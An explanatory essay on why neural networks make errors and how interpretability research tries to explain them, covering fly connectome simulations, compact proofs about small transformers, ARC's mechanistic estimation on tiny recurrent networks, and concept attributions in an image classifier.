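In *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, the journalist 许 (2026) reports on a model that joins a fruit fly's nerve cord to a virtual body with 96 leg muscles. When researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons descending from its brain showed activity similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons while it walked forward made it turn.

But realistic movement is weak evidence by itself. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues attached the connectome of a worm to the body of a fly. They trained an artificial neural network by trial and error to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The creature walked very much like a fly, although a worm has no legs and so no wiring for walking. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) describes a similar weakness in popular demonstrations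 of virtual flies playing video games. The fly that played Beat Saber had practised one track so heavily that it made little use of what it saw and couldn't play other tracks.

Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) note in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* that a connectome shows which neurons can affect one another but not how strongly. A simulation of a fly can therefore turn out wrong, which makes it a test of a hypothesis. Rerunning an image classifier is not such a test, because the weights give every connection strength exactly. The classifier will again label the cow on the beach *camel*, whether the sand or the tan coat caused the error. Finding out which one did requires changing something, as the fly researchers did.

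### A short recipe and millions of weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, applied the microprocessor argument to trained networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and every step of the computation, yet Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody they knew could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They concluded that people understand networks best through the architecture, loss, learning rule and optimisation procedure used to make them.

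Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on how far one can compress what a system knows. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found comparable rules for Go. Recognising objects is also hard to compress, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from one another. For instance, balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. They report that researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the smaller networks were no easier for people to understand.

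Many scientists hope for something in between, like the temperature and pressure of a gas, which summarise the motion of huge numbers of molecules. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison works for brains, because gas molecules are interchangeable and have short memories, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of events as far back as birth. The units of a trained network aren't interchangeable either. In the toy classifier, *sand* was 3 and *shape* was 2, and the network answered *camel*. Swapping the two values changes the logits to 3.6 for *camel* and 5 for *cow*, so the network answers *cow*. The average of the two values is 2.5 in both cases, so it can't explain the error.

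This is a strong argument against expecting a one-page description that could perform the network's task, but an explanation of an error doesn't have to perform that task. "It relied on the background" couldn't be used to classify photographs, yet it may still be the right explanation of why the network labels cows on beaches as camels. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that a simplified model could be useful for predicting something like eye movements.

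The recipe also doesn't explain most errors on its own. The same code, trained on cows on beaches and camels in meadows, would have produced a network with different weaknesses. Lillicrap and Kording include the training data among the things nobody can summarise, since a person who heard every image and label described would still not grasp them as a whole. But the fact that nearly all the camels in the training data stood on sand may be enough to explain the error on the cow.

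Since 2019, researchers have made progress with descriptions between the recipe and the weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they can now identify circuits responsible for particular behaviours. But a circuit may capture only some of the computation behind a behaviour, and showing that it is sufficient, or that no other circuit would fit equally well, can be difficult. Lindsay's more general answer to Lillicrap and Kording is that a satisfying description of a trained network is not guaranteed, but it seems reasonable to expect one shorter than a list of all its weights and activations. If extensive work failed to find one, that would also be worth knowing.

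### Systems that can only be run

A more pessimistic view is that some systems have no useful summary. Scientists call a system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its future state without working through every step in between. The solar system is largely reducible, because astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be far in the future without tracing its whole path. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on AI safety, quotes ecologists who think many ecosystems are irreducible, and argues that very capable AI systems plausibly will be too. If so, the most efficient way to predict what such a system will do in an environment is to run it there rather than study its circuits.

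A commenter on the essay agreed that nobody can predict the individual moves of the game-playing program AlphaZero without running it, but somebody who knows roughly how it works can still predict that it will win. According to the essay itself, rough models can make reliable but limited predictions about irreducible systems. For example, the ecologists it quotes say they can't foresee which species will fill a particular gap in a forest canopy, but they can predict approximately which species will make up the forest. An engineer may likewise be able to predict a classifier's error rate on photographs of beaches without knowing which photographs it will get wrong.

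Irreducibility would do little harm for an image classifier anyway. Running one on a photograph takes a fraction of a second, so nobody needs a shortcut to its answer. Engineers need to know how the classifier will handle photographs they don't yet have, and a rough rule about cows on sand would help with that even if it was sometimes wrong.

In the chess example, we can predict that the program will win because it is good at the game, but that doesn't help explain a game it loses. To explain a loss, we would need a rough fact about the program's weaknesses, such as a type of position that it regularly misjudges. Computational irreducibility doesn't rule out such facts, but some errors may have nothing in common that a person could state briefly.

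## A small network run on every possible input

When a network has few enough possible inputs, researchers can run it on all of them and list every error. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this with 151 small networks and compared the results with much shorter arguments based on how the networks work.

Each network receives a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. The 64 numbers serve as its labels, and the correct one is a matter of arithmetic, so it can't be disputed as ImageNet's labels can. Gross and colleagues trained each network on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible. Gross said in *40*, a podcast episode (Filan 2025), that running a network on every sequence takes about a minute. On average, the networks got 99.92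 per cent of the sequences right and made about 13,400 errors each.

### How the networks find the largest number

These networks are small versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots. A step called attention gives each item in a sequence a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the network combines information from the items in proportion to their weights.

The networks in this study have only one attention step, which gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to by raising the logit for that number. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25, nearly all the weight goes to 40, so 40 gets the highest logit. The networks receive the numbers as unrelated symbols and have to learn from examples which ones are larger.

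Gross and colleagues had good evidence for this mechanism. A network's attention scores form a table of 64 × 64 entries, one for each pairing of the last number in the sequence with a number it might attend to. When they broke the table down into patterns, the strongest was about 620 times stronger than the next, and it varied with the size of the number attended to. Position in the sequence hardly mattered, since ablating the part that makes attention depend on position changed average accuracy from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

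### Three proofs of accuracy

The researchers used this explanation to prove that each network gets at least a certain share of sequences right. Each proof combines a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights with a mathematical argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and the bound is tight if it is close to the true accuracy. Proving that a network is at least 0 per cent accurate takes no work, so a short proof is of interest only if its bound is reasonably tight.

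The exhaustive run is itself a proof, with a perfectly tight bound, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

A much shorter proof groups the sequences. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network further towards a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. To certify that the network gets 12, 40, 7, 25 right, the program checks 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25, assuming the least favourable order of the first three numbers. If the network passes both checks, it must also get the mixed sequence right. The program therefore only has to consider combinations of three different numbers. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible input values, which is 64 here.

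The sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it relies more on the mechanism, particularly the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. This lets the program treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume that each does as much harm as the worst of them. The program also calculates the worst-case effects of different parts of the network separately and adds them up, even if no single sequence could produce them all. When the two largest numbers are too close together, it counts the network as wrong.

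| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive run | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% (exact) | 2³⁰ (about 1.1 billion) |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ (about 8,000) |

The last column measures how much the explanation leaves out. It is the count of numbers that someone who accepted the explanation would still have to look up to know what the network does. The exhaustive run explains nothing, so they would need all 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. With the cubic proof, they would need only a few tables, such as one of attention scores and one of how attending to each number changes each logit.

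The advantage of the shorter proofs grows quickly with sequence length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, an exhaustive run would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far too many to carry out. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and still guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent.

### Where the errors are

The exhaustive run gives a network's exact error rate and identifies every wrong answer, but it doesn't explain any of them. The short proofs do use an explanation, but they can't establish whether the network is right on the sequences they fail to certify. All the errors must be among those sequences, since a valid proof never certifies a wrong answer. The cubic proof leaves an average of about 787,000 sequences uncertified, and the network gets only about 1 in 60 of them wrong. The sub-cubic proof leaves an average of 5 million uncertified, and the network gets about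 1 in 370 of them wrong.

The details of the mechanism help explain these errors, whereas the summary "it attends to the largest number and copies it" explains none of them, because a network that did this perfectly would never be wrong. Suppose a network answers 19 to the sequence 20, 19, 19, 19. The 20 gets 3.4 times as much attention weight as each 19, but there are three 19s, so the 20 gets only 53 per cent of the total. A small disturbance elsewhere in the network could then change the answer to 19. If the three 19s were 15s, the 20 would get over 99 per cent.

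Measurements on the network the researchers studied most closely also point to near-ties. Attending to the largest number usually puts its logit at least 7 ahead of the others. A smaller number can typically favour a wrong logit by up to 43, but the network gives it less weight. If it is 1 below the largest number, its effect shrinks to about 13, still enough to overturn a lead of 7. If it is 3 below, the effect is only about 1.1. These worst-case figures show where errors are possible but don't measure how many there are.

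Copying could also cause errors, because it becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which is true of 2,401 sequences. Even if a network got all of them wrong, they would make up less than a fifth of the average number of errors.

A few errors may also come from parts of the networks that the explanation treats as unimportant. Removing the effect of position on attention raised average accuracy by only about 0.01 percentage points, but that is about an eighth of the average error rate of 0.08 per cent. Both accuracy figures are rounded, so the true share could be much smaller or larger. Still, a researcher who ignores a part because it barely affects accuracy may miss the cause of some errors.

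Running the network on every possible input gives a complete list of its errors. One could use that list to test all this directly by counting the kinds of error the mechanism suggests: those that involve near-ties, those that involve only small numbers, and those that disappear when position no longer has any effect.

### Why small unexplained terms compound

Most of the accuracy that the shorter proofs fail to guarantee is lost to individually small terms. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as pessimistic ablation, in which the program sets whatever the explanation omits to the worst possible values instead of zero.

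A simple example shows how much this can loosen a guarantee. The sum of 100 terms, each either 0.1 or −0.1 at random, is typically about 1 away from zero, because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Somebody who doesn't know the signs can guarantee only that the sum is no more than 10 away. If 100 such sums are each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1 at random and then added up, the result is still typically about 1 away from zero, but the guaranteed limit grows to 100. Each further step would make the limit ten times larger.

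Something similar happens with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four tables together. Once the main patterns are removed, what is left of each table looks like noise. In the most closely studied network, the product of these leftovers never changes the difference between two scores by more than 1.85. Increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the leftovers have little effect. But calculating their product takes too many operations for the shortest proofs, which have to work out a limit from the four tables separately. The best method of doing this gives a limit of 5.7, one that takes fewer operations gives 97, and a very crude one gives 2,732. With a limit of 97, a proof can't rule out that the leftovers outweigh a difference of 13 between two numbers. Using the second method instead of the first lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 67.5 to 31.6 per cent for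 the same network.

The leftovers have some structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftovers' entries with random values of similar size, the largest effect was usually about 1.3, and the real figure of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher. They suspect that the structure comes from the training data. When the largest number in a random sequence is high, the next largest tends to be further below it, so small mistakes in attention matter less and training puts less pressure on the network to remove them. If they are right, explaining this structure, which the mechanistic explanation had treated as noise, requires a fact about the training data.

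Gross and colleagues think there may often be no short explanation of why such terms fail to add up. One response is to estimate accuracy from how the terms usually combine, rather than prove a guarantee for the worst case.

### Does proof length measure explanation?

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and turned into a way of grading explanations. The grade depends on the time needed to check the proof, regardless of how long it took to find. Someone who doesn't understand a network can still prove that it is at least 50 per cent accurate by running it on half of the possible inputs, if it gets all of those right. An explanation gets credit for making it possible to prove a higher accuracy with the same amount of computation. The cubic proof does much better than running the network, because the same number of operations would be enough to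 test well under 0.1 per cent of the sequences.

There is also evidence that some of the improvement comes from knowing the mechanism. One trick in the sub-cubic proof relies on certain parts of the network hardly varying from one number to another. Without that trick, the proof is about as long, but its guarantee falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent. The bounds also tended to be tighter for networks whose attention scores followed the single pattern of size more closely. Even where this connection was clearest, it accounted for less than half of the variation between networks.

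But a proof can also be short for reasons that have little to do with explanation. The cubic proof is shorter partly because the program stores intermediate results instead of recalculating them. Its way of grouping sequences is also valid for any network with this architecture, trained or untrained. The same program would run on an untrained network in about the same number of operations, but the resulting bound would be very poor. One can therefore learn little about a particular network from proof length without also considering tightness. The finding that shorter proofs leave fewer unexplained dimensions is also less impressive than it sounds, because the program has to look up each unexplained number, which lengthens the proof.

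Philosophers have raised a similar problem about compression in general, since a computer can compress a text into a .zip file without understanding it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies that even this compression depends on some structure in the text, and that we should ask which structure it captures. This seems right for the proofs too. They capture the structure that makes a network accurate, which may not be the structure behind its errors. When a network gets about one in every 1,250 sequences wrong, a proof could certify every correct answer, and so get the best possible grade for tightness, without explaining any of the errors.

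### Rival explanations and larger networks

The method has been most useful for comparing explanations of the same network. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that take two reorderings of five objects and output the single reordering equivalent to applying one after the other. One earlier team had argued that such networks represent reorderings as matrices and multiply them, and another that they sort the reorderings into sets. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and proposed an account that combined the two.

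Wu and colleagues then turned all three accounts into proofs. Their program uses an explanation to build an idealised version of the network and calculates how far the real one could depart from it, so a false explanation leads to a poor bound and never to a false guarantee. Using the new account, the program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy in a third of the time an exhaustive run takes, but only for 45 per cent of the networks. They could get no useful bound from either of the earlier accounts. That counts against those accounts as complete explanations, though there may be a better way to turn them into proofs.

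For language models, the unexplained part is a much bigger problem. Researchers often identify a model's features by training a second, simpler network to imitate one of its layers, then studying the imitation. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated how far such imitations can depart from the original when synonyms replace words in a sentence. In GPT-2, an early language model, the possible departure was substantial and grew in later layers. Overcautious proofs can't fully explain this growth, because the largest departures they actually found also grew.

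Training the imitation differently made the proven limit on its error about 90 per cent lower in one layer. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest when the wording changed. They put this down mainly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21 per cent of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym. A faithful explanation should change in those cases too.

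*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a different approach that may be better suited to explaining errors. Its algorithms search image-recognition networks for circuits that provably agree with the whole network throughout a range of similar inputs. Such a circuit must make the same mistakes as the network on those inputs, whereas a bound on accuracy can be proved without accounting for the mistakes. An engineer could then look for their cause in the circuit alone.

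## Three tiny networks with every weight known

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, prefers to make a best guess where the short proofs about the networks that find the largest number had to assume the worst. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) compares this to how mathematicians think about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits are zeros, but a tenth is the sensible estimate until somebody finds a pattern in them. When ARC applied this approach to the network in the proofs, its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees had.

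In January 2026, ARC published a collection of small trained networks for other researchers to try such estimates on. ARC's *AlgZoo* works through three of them, which have 10, 32 and 432 weights. Each reads a sequence of numbers and should return the position of the second-largest. Positions are counted from 0, so the right answer for 0.3, −1.2, 0.9 is 0.

| Weights | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy |
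|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | About 99.99% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% |

All three are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and carry a short list of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state starts at zero, and two equations describe everything that follows:

new hidden state = ReLU(H × old hidden state + I × next number)

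logits = O × final hidden state

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. I, H and O are the tables of input-to-hidden, hidden-to-hidden and hidden-to-output weights. A network with two hidden neurons that reads two numbers has 2 weights in I, 4 in H and 4 in O, for a total of 10.

### Accuracy by deduction

ARC proposes that explaining why a trained network does well means producing a "mechanistic estimate" of its accuracy, one deduced from the network's structure and not from its results on examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how strict this requirement is. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's outputs average 0, but the network then returns 1 on each of a hundred random inputs. A statistician would conclude that it nearly always returns 1. A mechanistic estimate uses 1 for those hundred inputs but keeps 0 for the rest, perhaps billions, until somebody finds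 a structural reason to expect a 1. One of ARC's researchers admits that the group has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that a network's unobserved behaviour resembles its observed behaviour.

Such an estimate can still be very inaccurate. Someone who knows only that a network chooses among ten positions might estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent, when it is actually 95.3 per cent. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

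One measure compares the squared difference between the estimated and true accuracy with the computation used to make the estimate. ARC averages the squared error over many networks, since a single estimate may be close by luck. The baseline is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the errors. For a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, 10,000 random sequences would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and four times as many would halve that error. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about the network's structure, can always do at least as well as sampling with the same computation.

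The other measure, surprise accounting, is counted in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The total for an explanation is the surprise of the explanation itself, which grows with each arbitrary fact it includes, plus the surprise that remains once it is accepted. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that returns TRUE for all 256 settings of its eight inputs. With no explanation, each of the 256 results could have gone either way, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the final gate is an OR adds 1 bit, because it might have been an AND. But an OR gate returns TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so the total falls to about 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. Checking this adds another 22 bits but removes all the remaining surprise, because either a statement or its negation is always true,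 so the total falls to 23.

These figures depend on which alternatives one thinks were possible. Specifying the OR gate takes 1 bit if the only alternative was an AND gate, but 4 bits if the designer could have used any of the 16 two-input gates.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimisation that went into choosing its weights, both measured in bits. Training finds weights that a random draw would hardly ever produce, so some facts about them should be surprising. By this standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, if no explanation has a lower total surprise. The same presumably applies to a list of errors that have nothing in common.

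### The network with ten weights

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. The smallest network gets this wrong for about 1 pair in 13,000, and ARC could derive that rate from the weights.

The two numbers, x₀ and x₁, can be plotted as a point on a plane. Because ReLU either passes a value on or replaces it with zero, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the difference between the two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the weights. In four of the wedges, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network is always right. The other two wedges lie along the diagonal, where x₀ and x₁ are close. In these, the network is always right only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, and after training they differ by about one part in 2,048.

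The line at which the network changes its answer is therefore tilted very slightly away from the diagonal, and the network is wrong about every pair that falls between the two lines. Pairs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve that ARC uses for its test inputs, are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The error rate is therefore the gap's share of a full circle, about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. Measuring it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of pairs.

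ARC puts the total surprise at about 40 bits. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs of all ten weights and the sizes of four of them, and 4 from checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four easy wedges. The remaining 22 come from a₀ and a₁ being nearly equal, with 11 bits for each of the two wedges along the diagonal. ARC thinks the total plausibly matches the optimisation that training did, because training probably had to bring the coefficients that close together. But ARC gives no separate figure for the optimisation, so calling this "full understanding" is a judgement.

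More than half of the surprise thus comes from the same fact as the errors. The explanation takes as given that the coefficients differ by one part in 2,048. Explaining why training stopped there, and not at one part in a million, would require studying the training.

### An error derived from one weight

The analysis also allowed ARC to choose ten weights by hand that never give a wrong answer. The input-to-hidden weights are (1, −1), the hidden-to-hidden rows are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If we call the hidden neurons A and B, this means:

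new A = ReLU(−1 × old A + 1 × old B + 1 × next number)

new B = ReLU(1 × old A − 1 × old B − 1 × next number)

logit for position 0 = A − B

logit for position 1 = B − A

Changing the lower-left hidden weight, by which B multiplies old A, from 1 to 1.1 produces an invented example network that is not part of AlgZoo. For the input pair (1, 1.03), the right answer is position 0 because the smaller number comes first. The full trace has six lines.

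| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A after reading 1 | ReLU(1 × 1) | 1 |
| B after reading 1 | ReLU(−1 × 1) | 0 |
| A after reading 1.03 | ReLU(−1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 1.03) | 0.03 |
| B after reading 1.03 | ReLU(1.1 × 1 − 1 × 0 − 1 × 1.03) | 0.07 |
| Logit for position 0 | 0.03 − 0.07 | −0.04 |
| Logit for position 1 | 0.07 − 0.03 | 0.04 |

The network answers position 1, which is wrong. This trace is short enough for anybody to follow, unlike the printout for the cow on the beach, but it still doesn't show whether the network would also get (1, 1.06) wrong.

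To find that out, we have to treat the inputs as variables. If x₀ is positive and x₁ is slightly larger, A ends at x₁ − x₀ and B at 1.1x₀ − x₁. The network is right only when A is larger than B, which requires x₁ to be more than 1.05x₀. If x₀ is negative, A is zero after the first step, so the altered weight multiplies zero and has no effect. The network is therefore wrong exactly when x₀ is positive and x₁ lies between x₀ and 1.05x₀. These inputs form a wedge of about 1.4 degrees in the plane, so the network gets about 0.39 per cent of Gaussian pairs wrong.

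This explanation's predictions are easy to check by hand. The network should get (1, 1.06) right and (100, 103) wrong. A gap of 0.03 isn't enough to cause an error, because the network gets both (0.1, 0.13) and (−1, −0.97) right.

It also shows more than one way to repair the network. One is to change the 1.1 back to 1. Another is to leave the 1.1 alone and change the weight by which A multiplies old A from −1 to −0.9. The pair (1, 1.03) then gives logits of 0.06 and −0.06, and all the other errors disappear too. The network changes its answer where x₁ equals x₀ times the average size of these two weights, so the errors come from an average of 1.05 where it should be 1. Blaming the one weight that differs from the original network is accurate, but the imbalance between the two weights is the better explanation because it covers both repairs.

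### From 32 weights to 432

One could also analyse the 32-weight network region by region, but ARC no longer considers that adequate. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, and every check adds surprise. For a much longer computation, the total surprise would far exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, which limits how much optimisation training can have put into them. Checking every region would also take more computation than sampling. ARC therefore used approximate symmetries in the network to reduce the number of checks, and produced two estimates of its accuracy that roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than for the smallest one. A version with hand-set weights gets 99.99 per cent of sequences right, compared with 98.5 per cent for the trained network.

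For the 432-weight network, ARC instead looked for features in the hidden state, as researchers do with much larger networks. It identified what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. Neuron 2 holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, or zero if those numbers are all negative. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds neuron 2's value. Neuron 7 tracks how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same, but each ignores one particular earlier number.

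Such "leave-one-out maximums" are useful for this task because ignoring the largest number in a sequence lowers the maximum to the second-largest, while ignoring any other number leaves it unchanged. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that computes all ten of these maximums with 22 hidden neurons. It gets 99 per cent of sequences right.

It is less clear whether the trained network follows that plan. Most of its other 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC has not found counterparts for most of its neurons in the handmade network. ARC's descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and less accurate for the more complicated ones. The trained network is wrong about 4.7 per cent of sequences, compared with 1 per cent for the handmade one, so most of its errors probably come from departures from the plan, which the description of the five neurons omits. ARC calls its explanation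 incomplete because it can't derive the network's 95.3 per cent accuracy from it. It has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that does as well as sampling on this network, and says it would consider that a major breakthrough.

### Attempts on the larger network

Two readers soon posted partial analyses. One, in a comment on *AlgZoo*, found a formula for the inputs to four of the neurons. It combines the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with multipliers that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variation in these inputs, though only about 95 per cent in some subsets. The reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce this pattern, and didn't yet know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which is its required output.

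The other reader, Martin Keane, found that ablating almost any neuron badly damaged the network's accuracy. He learned more by changing the inputs. When he replaced every number except the two largest with zero, the network got 100 per cent right. The position of the second-largest number doesn't depend on the eight smaller ones, yet the network seems to err only when they are present. Keane didn't need to understand any neuron to find this way of preventing the errors, but his result doesn't show which sequences the network will get wrong because of the smaller numbers, or how many.

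Keane then described how the network encodes its answer. The hidden state moves along a spiral as the sequence proceeds, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. A smaller shift in the hidden state indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Someone replied asking Keane to use this to estimate the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane worked out which neurons are active at each step and derived a formula for the final hidden state, with different values for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. But the formula contains only those two numbers, and the network makes no errors on them alone, so the formula can't account for the network's errors until somebody adds the other eight.

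ARC's later progress has been on networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks with up to 256 neurons in each layer. Their method starts with the distribution of possible inputs and calculates summary statistics of the activations layer by layer, such as their averages and how they vary together, without running any inputs through the network. With four hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling for the same amount of computation, but with eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

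The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With about 5,700 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event with a probability below 1 in 5,700. For events a hundred times rarer, Wu and colleagues had a typical error of less than 30 per cent with a similar amount of computation. This would be very useful for rare classification errors, which a test set may not contain. But a network with random weights hasn't learned a task, so it has no errors to explain. Training adds structure to the weights that the method doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues list trained networks among the open problems. When ARC announced a public contest to improve on these results, again with random networks, it wrote that good estimates for trained networks are hard to produce "even for tiny models".

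In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) explains why he thinks the approach could eventually work for large networks. He can measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of mathematics problem, but he can't derive the rate from how the model works. In mathematics and physics, by contrast, people have nearly always explained surprising results eventually. He considers it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist too, but gives less than even odds that finding them won't be too much harder than training the networks. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent.

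### Does anybody have to understand it?

Even if ARC succeeded, people might not understand the network any better. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC says that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human, because an algorithm would read it. AIcrowd's *Problem setup*, a guide to the contest, distinguishes mechanistic estimation from mechanistic interpretability, which it describes as understanding what neurons represent. ARC is willing to call its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not" interpretability. A summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, suggests instead that the conjecture about matching sampling could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

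One advantage of ARC's standard is that an estimate is easy to check against the measured accuracy. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, by a writer outside the group, welcomes the standard as a clear goal in a field that has had vaguer ones, such as producing explanations that humans can understand. For example, the account of the 432-weight network's five neurons is intelligible and seems roughly true, and without the demand for an estimate one might easily have taken it for an explanation of the whole network.

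But an error rate, however it is derived, doesn't show which inputs the network gets wrong. If we this time raise the weight by which A multiplies old B from 1 to 1.1 in the network with hand-set weights, and leave the others as ARC set them, the error rate is still 0.39 per cent. But the network now gets (1, 1.03) right and (−1, −1.03) wrong, and all its errors are on inputs with a negative x₀. The two altered networks have the same accuracy but no errors in common, so their accuracy can't explain the errors of either.

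ARC has a partial answer, which it developed for a different reason. It requires an explanation to support good estimates for a whole range of questions about the network, because an explanation that only had to yield one number could simply state that number. One of these questions might be how accurate the network is when x₀ is positive, and the two altered networks differ on this, at about 99.2 per cent and 100 per cent. An algorithm that answered many such questions would tell people what would have happened if things had been different, which is what Woodward asks of an explanation, even if nobody could follow its reasoning. But people would still have to think of asking about the sign of x₀, whereas working through the algebra for the ten weights shows that the sign matters.

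## A basketball photograph classified as volleyball

Nobody can do that kind of algebra on a network that classifies photographs, but researchers can divide each logit for a single photograph among the features that contributed to it, much as we divided the *camel* logit between *sand* and *shape*. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built image classifiers in which these shares add up exactly to the logit. One classifier labelled a basketball photograph *volleyball*, and the researchers used the shares to examine why.

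### Dividing a logit among concepts

Most networks are hard to divide up like this, partly because each unit adds a fixed number to the weighted sum of its inputs. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a B-cos network, which has no such numbers. Each of its units multiplies the weighted sum of its inputs by a factor between 0 and 1, which is higher the more closely the pattern of the inputs matches the pattern of the weights. These factors are known for any given photograph, so each logit is a sum of activations multiplied by known numbers.

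Parchami-Araghi and colleagues inserted a sparse autoencoder into this network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations at each point of the image as a mixture of a few patterns from a long list. For the basketball photograph, the list had 16,384 patterns, and at most 16 could be active at any point. Nobody chose the patterns in advance. The researchers call every pattern a concept, although volunteers found some of them hard to interpret.

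The classifier's later layers receive only the activations that this autoencoder has rewritten, so the autoencoder is part of the classifier, unlike the imitations of layers that researchers studied in GPT-2. Adding it lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 per cent.

Six concepts stood out among those that contributed most to the two logits. Four of them (a ball, jerseys, limbs and a person in a sports shirt) contributed to both *volleyball* and *basketball*. A fifth contributed only to *volleyball* and a sixth only to *basketball*.

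The concept names need some caution. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried an automatic naming method, its best names for the sports shirt and the limbs were "rugby" and "flexible". It named the last two concepts "volleyball" and "basketball", but explaining that the network answered *volleyball* because it detected volleyball is nearly circular. Learning more requires looking at which parts of the photograph activated the concept.

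People usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most, and the name may not fit the other inputs that activate it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) describes this problem in a language model. An annotator found that the label fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92 per cent of the cases checked, but such labels did not reliably describe what the features did on other inputs. The "ball" concept in the basketball photograph might similarly be a concept for round orange things.

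### Volleyball rather than basketball

The numbers in this table are made up, but the concepts are the six from the photograph.

| Concept | Contribution to *volleyball* | Contribution to *basketball* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1.6 | 1.5 | +0.1 |
| Jerseys | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| Person in a sports shirt | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Limbs | 1.1 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Volleyball only | 0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |
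| Basketball only | 0 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
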